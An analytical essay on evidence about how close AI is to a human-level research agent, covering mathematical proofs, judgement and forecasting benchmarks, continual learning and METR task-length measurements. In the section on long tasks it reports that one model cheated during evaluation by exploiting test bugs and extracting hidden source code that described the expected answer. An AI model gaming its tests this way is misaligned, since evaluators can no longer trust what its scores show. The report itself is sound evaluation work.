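In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current language models already have general intelligence. From the account by Johnson for the University of California and the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, their argument has roughly these steps:

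1. General intelligence means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, with both breadth and depth. Individual humans have it.
2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like mind or superhuman ability, since no individual human meets all of those requirements either.
3. People recognise general intelligence in each other from behaviour, so the same kind of evidence should count for machines.
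4. Language models provide that evidence. They can pass for human in conversation, and they perform at expert level in several fields.
5. The abilities they lack, such as moving a body or setting their own goals, are not essential to intelligence.

For the fourth step, Johnson mentions an experiment in which people chatting by text judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. Chen and colleagues' expert tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. They also describe a superhuman tier of revolutionary discoveries, but they do not require it because few humans reach it.

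The second step is hard to dispute. Most of the replies concern the other four.

Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks Chen and colleagues change their definition during the argument. They begin with the tasks humans can do, but when critics point out that some of these tasks need a body, they accuse the critics of bias towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on known kinds of test are a weaker standard.

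The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the third step with an old counterexample. A table large enough to list a good reply to every possible message would behave intelligently but have no intelligence. When a person gives a good answer, we also know that a human brain produced it, and Maudlin considers this proper evidence rather than prejudice. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise traces the argument to functionalism and rejects that theory of mind as a basis for the claim.

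For research, it would not matter whether a machine was truly intelligent, since a table of good experiments would speed up science as much as a mind that thought of them. But Maudlin's point about evidence still matters. When a student passes a hard exam, we can infer much about abilities the exam did not test, because we know how people come to pass exams. The same inference is less safe for a machine. Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the example of language models rating news sources, which often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. The models gave confident ratings even when the evidence was thin, whereas people often withheld judgement.

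The fourth step also has to account for some surprising failures. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, human testers solved all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both since replaced by newer models. The scoring exaggerates the gap because it squares the ratio of human actions to the model's actions. A system that solved every game but took 15 times as many actions as a person would also score about 0.4%. But records of the games show that the models had real difficulties, such as dropping a correct idea or sticking with a wrong one.

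Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down AI's early solutions to open mathematical problems, partly because some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. This part of their reply is out of date, because the Navier–Stokes problem did not stay open through obscurity.

Will Conner disputes the fifth step, arguing that a generally intelligent system may have to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues compare language models with the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer questions. Conner objects that an oracle may be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. He also objects to their use of Stephen Hawking to show that intelligence doesn't need a body, because Hawking had one and chose his own goals.

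Chen and colleagues make a good case that general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect or human-like, but even if they are right, that would not establish premise 5. Operators can already run millions of agents, and these agents have not replaced human researchers, so a definition that today's models satisfy is too weak for the scenario. Todd objects on practical grounds to calling these models AGI, because people may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and be unprepared for systems that can do far more.

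### Why distance is more than one number

Researchers call an AI system with uneven abilities *jagged*. How far such a system is from human level depends on which ability is measured. In spring 2026, Todd judged the best models superhuman at recalling information and reading many languages, but worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

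A single score can make the remaining distance look more predictable than it is. The Hendrycks score rose by 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than two and a half years apart. At that pace, the missing 43 points would take about another three and a half years. But mathematics contributed 6 of the 30 points and can contribute no more, and long-term storage contributed none, so the trend in storage alone gives no date. A new method for storing memories might also fill most of the gap at once, which neither the overall trend nor the storage trend would predict.

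The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. Two systems could both score 90%, one lacking all long-term storage and the other lacking all auditory processing. The missing storage would hinder research more, because a researcher who forgot every experiment overnight would need constant help, while a deaf researcher can do excellent work.

### The definition the scenario needs

The scenario needs a worker that can do research, but several of the definitions include abilities that research doesn't require. GPT-5 lost 7 of the 10 points available for speed on tasks such as drawing with a mouse or reacting to sounds and images, although language models write text many times faster than people speak. A system could fail these tests and still be a superb mathematician. The standard of automating most cognitive labour is too broad, because it also covers sales, teaching and management.

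The median human has never done research, and so is too low a standard for the scenario's effect on AI research. A system that could replace the best AI researchers would certainly be enough. One that matched an ordinary trained researcher might be enough for a smaller effect, but a laboratory could not make up the whole difference with more copies if Tadepalli is right that no number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford.

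The agents' weakest necessary skill matters most. In a human team, someone who plans badly can rely on a colleague who plans well, but if one agent plans badly, so do a million copies of it. People then have to do the planning, and their part of the work limits the speed of the whole laboratory, much as sequential steps limit the speed of a parallel program in Amdahl's law. To remove that limit, the agents must be able to do every necessary part of a researcher's job, including choosing the question and recognising a wrong result. They don't need skills the job doesn't require, such as video editing.

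## Problems with checkable answers and work that needs judgment

In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The best model in one test that year did only slightly better than chance at identifying which of two research proposals experts preferred. People tend to stress the mathematics if they think a human-level agent is close, and the weak judgement if they think it is further off.

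*Verifiable tasks* are tasks whose results a person or a program can check quickly and reliably. People disagree about what AI's success on them shows. If it is a sign of general ability, AI should soon manage the rest of a researcher's job. If it only shows that developers can train AI well when they can check the answers, the rest could take much longer.

### The strongest results

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals 0) lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line. The previous best result was 41.6%.

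On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof that he had found with Claude. Instead of an ordinary paper, he released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Few people had expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof.

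OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture a month earlier. Christopher Sogge had proposed it in 1991 to describe how waves focus. A wave can become extremely concentrated, but only briefly, so it is usually much less concentrated than at its peak. According to a Chinese news report, 杨's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction.

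The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "A or B or not C". The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes up to 2^*n* steps. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis was that any method would take exponential time in the worst case, with each extra variable multiplying the work by some fixed factor (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

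OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables, so each extra variable multiplies the running time by a factor that shrinks towards 1. An internal Claude model found the core of the method using 14 million output tokens. One agent writing 30 tokens a second would produce that many in about five and a half days.

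In physics, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in *TheoPhysEval*. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less.

AI has also done much larger calculations. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, challenged AI companies to solve a problem in a simplified theory of particles. Physicists already knew how to solve it in principle, but the amount of calculation made it hard. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), von Hippel reports that Claude met the challenge a month later.

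People contributed very different amounts to these results.

| Result | People's part before the answer | People's part afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge worked with Claude for months and chose the approach | Lean users checked the proof within a day, and mathematicians are still trying to explain it |
| Local smoothing conjecture | Sogge posed the problem, and others proved a special case | Outside experts are organising groups to understand the proof |
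| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Three computer scientists posed the problem | Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on the presentation, and two of the hypothesis's three authors are helping to lead a review of OpenAI's result |
| 50 physics calculations | People supplied the problems and their own solutions | They corrected several of those solutions after the model found errors |

Alpöge's part was the largest. He noticed that two ideas worked together in a simpler setting and looked for a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then did much of the technical work, some of it in areas he had not mastered. Most of OpenAI's mathematical results needed far less help. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), an issue of the newsletter The Hallway Track, cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of Alpöge's months of guidance with an OpenAI release in October, in which most results came from a single prompt.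 Anthropic states that the core algorithm for 3-SAT needed "no human input".

So expert guidance was important for the hardest of these problems but is no longer always necessary. Still, people had posed every problem, in some cases decades earlier, and many other people had already agreed that it was worth solving. None of these results tests whether AI can find such a question for itself. (Whether the proofs contain new concepts is a separate dispute, which a later section takes up.)

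### Work that somebody has to judge

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and had the results graded by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task.

The models often came fairly close to Epoch AI's standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models also reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. That standard is demanding, but agents would have to meet one like it to replace researchers.

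Most of the failures were errors of judgement. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They struggled to identify the most important findings, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. This last weakness makes the others harder to fix, because an agent that can't tell its report is worse has no reason to revise it.

The two companies' models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, but their grades for real work were 17 points apart. Benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters for this work. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rests mainly on an index of the same kind, so it may leave out the same thing.

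*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly. Models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and judged which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). The newer models scored near 50%, which is what guessing would give, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below that.

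These scores are imprecise because they are based on only 92 pairs. Someone who guessed every time would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best model's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The November scores are also too imprecise to show that newer models have become worse. But models are unlikely to have caught up with people, whose 77% is well outside the guessing range.

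The task is also hard to score. People disagreed with the experts' choices on nearly a quarter of the pairs, so a model might lose marks for correctly preferring a proposal that the experts had underrated. Finding out which proposal was better would require carrying out both and comparing the results, which could take months.

### Why a checker helps so much

Developers train models on verifiable tasks by *reinforcement learning*. In simplified form, it works like this:

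1. The model makes many attempts at a problem.
2. A checker scores each attempt. For a proof, this could be Lean, and for a program, a set of tests.
3. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones.
4. The developer repeats this with new problems, including harder ones as the model improves.

A program can check millions of answers by the same standard. This works even for problems nobody knows how to solve, as long as the program can verify a solution.

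For research proposals, the checker has to be a person or another model, and both make mistakes. Suppose one way of planning experiments is always better than another, and a developer wants to discover this from a judge who compares one plan of each kind at a time. The judge prefers the better plan with probability *q*. For the judge's preference to stand out from chance by two standard errors, the usual threshold in statistics, the developer needs about

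*n* = 4*q*(1 − *q*) / (*q* − 0.5)²

comparisons. If *q* is 0.77, *n* is about 10. If *q* is 0.6, it is 96. A judge as good as the best model in *TASTE* would therefore need about ten times as many comparisons as a person to teach the same lesson, if agreement with the experts is a fair measure of being right.

That might be affordable, because models are cheap to run. But the formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are random, and often they are not. If a model rates its own reports above better ones written by people, using it as the judge would train other models to write reports like its own, and more comparisons would strengthen this effect. The result would be similar when many agents search for errors in an automatic scorer.

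A checker is also useful after training, because a developer can make many attempts and keep the successful ones. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. About 234 of these (63%) were full solutions, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it attempted. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so failed attempts may not have used much either.

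In mathematics, a 6% success rate is very good if a computer can pick out the successes, as it could for the 42% of results that came with a complete Lean proof. If an agent wrote 4,000 research plans and 6% were excellent, someone would have to read them all to find the good ones, and would probably miss some.

Even in mathematics, a computer can't check everything. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, specialists had already settled this by examining the statement in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, as the Lean and Mathlib communities explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several others checked the steps of the proof.

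A formal proof also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) offers a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that still depends on 13 intermediate statements it doesn't prove. Anthropic had to compare its Lean proof about 3-SAT with the printed version, and Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that AI models made the comparison, not a mechanical check. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its own manuscripts as "raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding.

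### Will the gap last?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

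One reason to expect the gap to last is the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, and open-ended work provides few. A research director may make only a handful of major decisions a year, and the results depend on so much else that nobody can be sure which decisions were good. More computing power lets a model attempt more proofs, but it doesn't make the consequences of a research strategy appear sooner. Companies also tend to improve what they can measure, so they may put more effort into tasks their models already do well.

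Events in late 2026 fit this view. Between August and November, AI went from failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis to proving it with a mathematician's help. Scores on *TASTE* did not rise over the same months. But three months is a short time, and Wang did not test the internal models that companies use for their best mathematics.

AI can also improve rapidly at open-ended tasks while the gap between its ability on those and on verifiable tasks grows. Suppose ability on verifiable tasks grows tenfold a year, by some measure, and ability on open-ended tasks doubles. The gap will widen every year, but after three years AI will be eight times as good at open-ended tasks, which might be enough to match a human researcher. How far AI is from a human-level agent depends on how fast it is improving at open-ended tasks, and no published series of scores for research judgement is long enough to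 show that.

People who expect skills to carry over from problems with checkable answers to work that needs judgement can cite long mathematical proofs as evidence. Lean can check a finished proof, but it can't show which approach to try first. To find a long proof, a model has to abandon bad ideas early and recognise a promising one before it knows whether the idea will work. A model that did this for 3-SAT without human input must have some judgement about mathematical ideas, even though developers can only score the final result.

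This is a good reply to the claim that AI merely tries everything until something works, but it is less convincing as evidence about other fields. During training, a model can attempt a vast number of proofs and learn a little from each checked result about which approaches tend to succeed. It has no comparable experience of running a research programme. Williams describes the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

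AI research may be more like mathematics than wedding planning, though. Williams points out that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical work of making AI models more capable. Much of AI research can also be scored, for example by how much computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. Agents could therefore speed up that part a great deal before they were any good at open-ended work. But somebody has to decide which scores are worth improving, and in Epoch AI's tests the models struggled even to choose which findings to emphasise.

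### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting world events falls between these kinds of work. A forecaster has to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence, and no program can check the answer right away, but the event eventually happens or doesn't. AI should still be far behind people at forecasting if it can do well only where answers can be checked immediately, but it should be catching up if the skills of careful reasoning carry over.

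AI has caught up with professional forecasters. Metaculus, a website that scores forecasts, compared ten professionals with the ten best bots (programs that use AI models to research and answer questions) on questions from May to August 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The difference was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that the professionals led by 20 points. In September, AI systems also took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

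The comparison was between teams, so it doesn't show how one bot would do against one professional. Even so, closing a 20-point gap within about a year is strong evidence that AI can match experts outside mathematics and programming.

Progress in forecasting is weaker evidence that AI will soon have good judgement about research, because forecasting has thousands of past questions with known answers. A developer can give a model only the information available before an event and score its forecast immediately. This makes past questions almost as convenient for training as proofs, even though new questions may take months to resolve.

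Forecasting results therefore fit a narrower version of the argument for a lasting gap. In this version, AI improves quickly wherever there is a large record of outcomes, even if the task requires a lot of judgement. Research decisions currently have no such record, because laboratories rarely carry out the proposals they reject, so nobody learns whether those proposals would have worked.

A laboratory with many agents could have them predict the results of thousands of small experiments, run the experiments and train the agents on how well they predicted. In TasteVal, Claude often predicted an experiment's numerical result. Such training might make agents much better at choosing small experiments, where results arrive within hours or days. It would help less with choosing research programmes that take years, because few would finish in time to be used for training. An agent can also predict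 a result correctly without knowing whether the experiment was worth running.

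## Memory, learning on the job and long tasks

People who run a research programme for years have to remember what they tried, and they usually get better at the work as they go. Current AI agents have trouble with both. Some therefore expect agents to remain assistants until developers solve this problem. Others point out that agents already finish software tasks that take people days, and expect notes and frequent retraining to provide the memory and learning that agents still lack.

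### Where an agent keeps what it knows

A model's parameters hold many skills that are hard to write down. Because the parameters usually stay fixed after training, a model that has edited a thousand videos is no better at editing the next one.

The *context window* is the text a model can take into account at once, such as its instructions, documents and its own recent work. Models learn from this text in a limited way. After seeing a few corrected paragraphs, a model may write the next one in the right style, but the improvement lasts only while the corrections remain in the window.

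An agent can also write notes to a file and read them later. Notes last as long as anyone wants to keep them, but the agent has to recognise what is worth writing down and find it again when it's needed.

*Continual learning* means lasting improvement from experience after a system is put to use. It usually involves changing the parameters, though a good enough system of notes might have the same effect.

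A long job soon produces more text than the context window can hold. If the window holds a million tokens, an agent writing 30 tokens a second would fill it in a little over nine hours, even if it read nothing. An employee who reads, writes and hears 20,000 words a day goes through about 3.5 million tokens in six months. On a job that lasts for weeks, an agent therefore has to summarise or discard most of what it has read and written.

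### Learning the saxophone from notes

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case for continual learning in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help him tidy transcripts, choose clips and draft essays for his show. He rated their work five out of ten. It bothered him more that their work never improved, whereas his human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked.

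He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone in the following way. A student plays until the first mistake, then the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns this way, however good the notes become, because much of the skill comes from trying, listening and adjusting.

Patel thought summaries had the same weakness. When a session gets long, Anthropic's Claude Code replaces the earlier part with a summary. He found that Claude Code then sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

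He concluded that models could do many parts of a job but could not hold the job itself. He expected that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. In December, as quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he noted that AI companies were paying to train models specifically to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this is a waste of money if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not close.

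Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Copies of the AI could then combine what they had learned, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He thought such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly without better algorithms.

### Are notes and retraining enough?

A forecaster who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario replied in a comment on the essay that continual learning could arrive gradually. Developers might retrain a model on its recent work every week, and later every day. This would be clumsy, but automated AI researchers could then find a better method within months.

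Ryan Greenblatt also replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He thinks AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but both are improving, so he considers the difference one of degree. He also thought that ordinary retraining would probably have solved Patel's problems with the podcast, and that most agents failed for other reasons, such as getting confused.

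Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and he expects AI training runs to use 10^27, more than 3,000 times as many. An AI trained at that scale would already be vastly superhuman if it learned as much per operation as a person does. He therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it learns that efficiently, by practicing far more than a person needs to.

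Inefficient learning matters less when many copies of a model use the result. If a model needs a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn Excel, but a million copies then use the skill, the practice per copy is a thousandth of what a person needs. This is a good answer to Patel's dilemma for common skills. It doesn't help with knowledge that only one employer needs, such as which jokes a particular audience enjoys, because one job provides little practice material and few copies would share the benefit.

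AI research needs both common skills, such as programming, and local knowledge, such as why a laboratory gave up on a method last spring. A laboratory is unusually well placed to teach a model local knowledge because it owns the model, can retrain it whenever it likes and keeps records of every experiment.

In experiments from 2026, Wang and colleagues' agents did better on most tasks when they could read each other's reports, which gives some support for using notes. But those tests were far shorter than a job that lasts for weeks. Researchers at METR describe a "tortoise-hare" pattern in which agents tend to beat people when both have a small budget of time or money, and people tend to win when the budget is large. This would fit Patel's argument if people win because they keep improving for longer on the same problem, but the pattern could have other causes.

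### How METR measures long tasks

METR's *time horizon* is the most widely used measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals do each task while METR times them. METR averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without a reliable time, it uses estimates.
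2. An agent attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five.

The curve in METR (2026) can be written as

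chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of *h*. If β is smaller, the agent is less reliable on short tasks and the 80% horizon is shorter still.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, which the agent usually finishes several times faster. METR leaves out work that splits easily into separate pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would still count as one-hour tasks. This makes the measure useful here, because extra copies of an agent can't easily make up for a short horizon.

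### From minutes to a working week

In early 2024, the best agents had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about four minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reached 17.4 hours at 50% reliability and 3.1 hours at 80%. In METR's fit to models since 2023, the task length at 50% reliability doubles every 129 days.

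In November METR published new results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the length would reach a month of work about seven months later and a year of work about 13 months after that.

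The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as two people's times usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

However, the same proportional increase in task length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons in 2024 was within the 2-to-30-minute range, but the growth since then was not.

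Long tasks were also scarce before November. Of the 228 tasks in the earlier set, 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those. None took longer than 30 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The measurement for Mythos Preview was 17.4 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR ignored those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

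### Twelve minutes at OpenAI

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Real work is messier, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published more detailed results on its own research in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

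Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these results and similar ones from Google to argue that forecasters have relied too much on METR's graph. A projection from benchmark scores put the best models' horizon at 80% success at 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

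The 26.7 hours is a harsh comparison because METR never measured it. If the 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview had grown at METR's usual rate, it would have reached about 7 hours by September. But even 7 hours is more than 30 times OpenAI's figure.

Part of the gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If a tenth of researchers' requests are impossible or too vague for anyone, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it may manage only on very short tasks.

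Another part of the gap may come from the people in the comparison. METR times people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or someone in the first week of a job. A researcher who knows the code might finish in 12 minutes what would take a newcomer hours. If so, the two horizons are closer than they look, but the reason supports Patel's argument that people become valuable as they gain experience in a job. Even if agents reached a one-month horizon on METR's tasks, we still wouldn't know whether an agent gets better at its job over a month.

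### Does a task get more dangerous as it goes on?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail at long tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success is then

0.5^(*t*/*h*)

An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks has to succeed for two such hours in a row to finish a two-hour task, so it finishes 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. On a four-hour task it succeeds about 6% of the time. Small error rates compound in the same way. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time.

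The model also predicts the 80% horizon. Solving 0.5^(*t*/*h*) = 0.8 gives *t* = 0.32*h*, so the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. The table compares this prediction with the horizons that Metavert took from METR's data.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
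| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

All six models do worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from their results on long ones. OpenAI's own results show the same pattern. If agents succeed on 46% of tasks of about three hours, a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of 52 minutes, rather than 12.

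METR's method exaggerates the mismatch. A few failures on very easy tasks make its curve too flat, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR also tried a *Weibull* curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. It predicted unseen results about as well as the usual curve. With this curve and a correction for errors in the human times, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes, still 5.5 times its 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes.

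The later data therefore support Ord's general idea that success falls steadily with task length, but not a constant failure rate. The difference is large for long tasks. A Weibull curve raises *t*/*h* to a power, and the original figures for Opus 4.6 correspond to a power of about 0.5. At that power, an agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 38% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Ord's model predicts a quarter of that success rate for four-hour tasks.

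Differences between tasks probably explain much of this. GPT-5 had a horizon of just over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures therefore came mainly from tasks it couldn't do rather than from random slips.

How much a laboratory could gain from running more copies depends on why the agents fail. If every failure were random, at least one of a hundred agents, each with a 6% chance of success, would almost certainly solve a four-hour task, and a checker could pick out the correct solution. But on the tasks where GPT-5 always failed, a hundred copies would probably fail too.

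### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the percentage of projects on which judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Unlike most of METR's tasks, these projects include a lot of work that no program could grade, such as video editing.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

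People who expect human-level agents soon can point to a sixteenfold improvement in little more than a year on varied work judged by humans. This is some of the best evidence that progress extends beyond problems with checkable answers. Sceptics can reply that the best agent still falls short on nearly six projects in ten. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that can finish week-long software tasks, matched the professionals on only about a fifth of the projects.

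A freelance project also suits a worker without long-term memory, because the client writes down what a stranger needs to know. So a score of 100% would mean that agents could replace freelancers on such projects, but it wouldn't show whether they could replace Patel's video editor, who improves over six months with the same client.

### What experts thought was missing in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute asked experts what kept current AI systems from automating most cognitive labour. Its report identified eight limitations, and its summary describes six of them. Most of the experts believed that scaling up language models could be enough to reach AGI, so the list leaves out much of the case for a completely different approach.

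| Limitation | Position in 2025 | Overtaken by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | AI lagged behind its results in mathematics and coding | Partly: it improved greatly at freelance projects, but its judgement of research is still weak |
| Long tasks | People were ahead on tasks of more than a few hours, and the trend pointed to month-long tasks by 2030 | Yes, for well-specified software tasks |
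| Complex environments | A Claude model ran a vending machine without making a profit | Unclear: most newer tests still have clear instructions |
| Reliability | Small errors added up, and models were often confidently wrong | No: horizons are still much shorter at 80% than at 50% |
| Adaptability | Models had no natural way to keep learning after release | No: agents still rely mainly on notes and long contexts |
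| Original insight | AI-written papers mostly recycled existing ideas | Partly: AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, but Epoch AI still saw it reuse ideas in research tasks |

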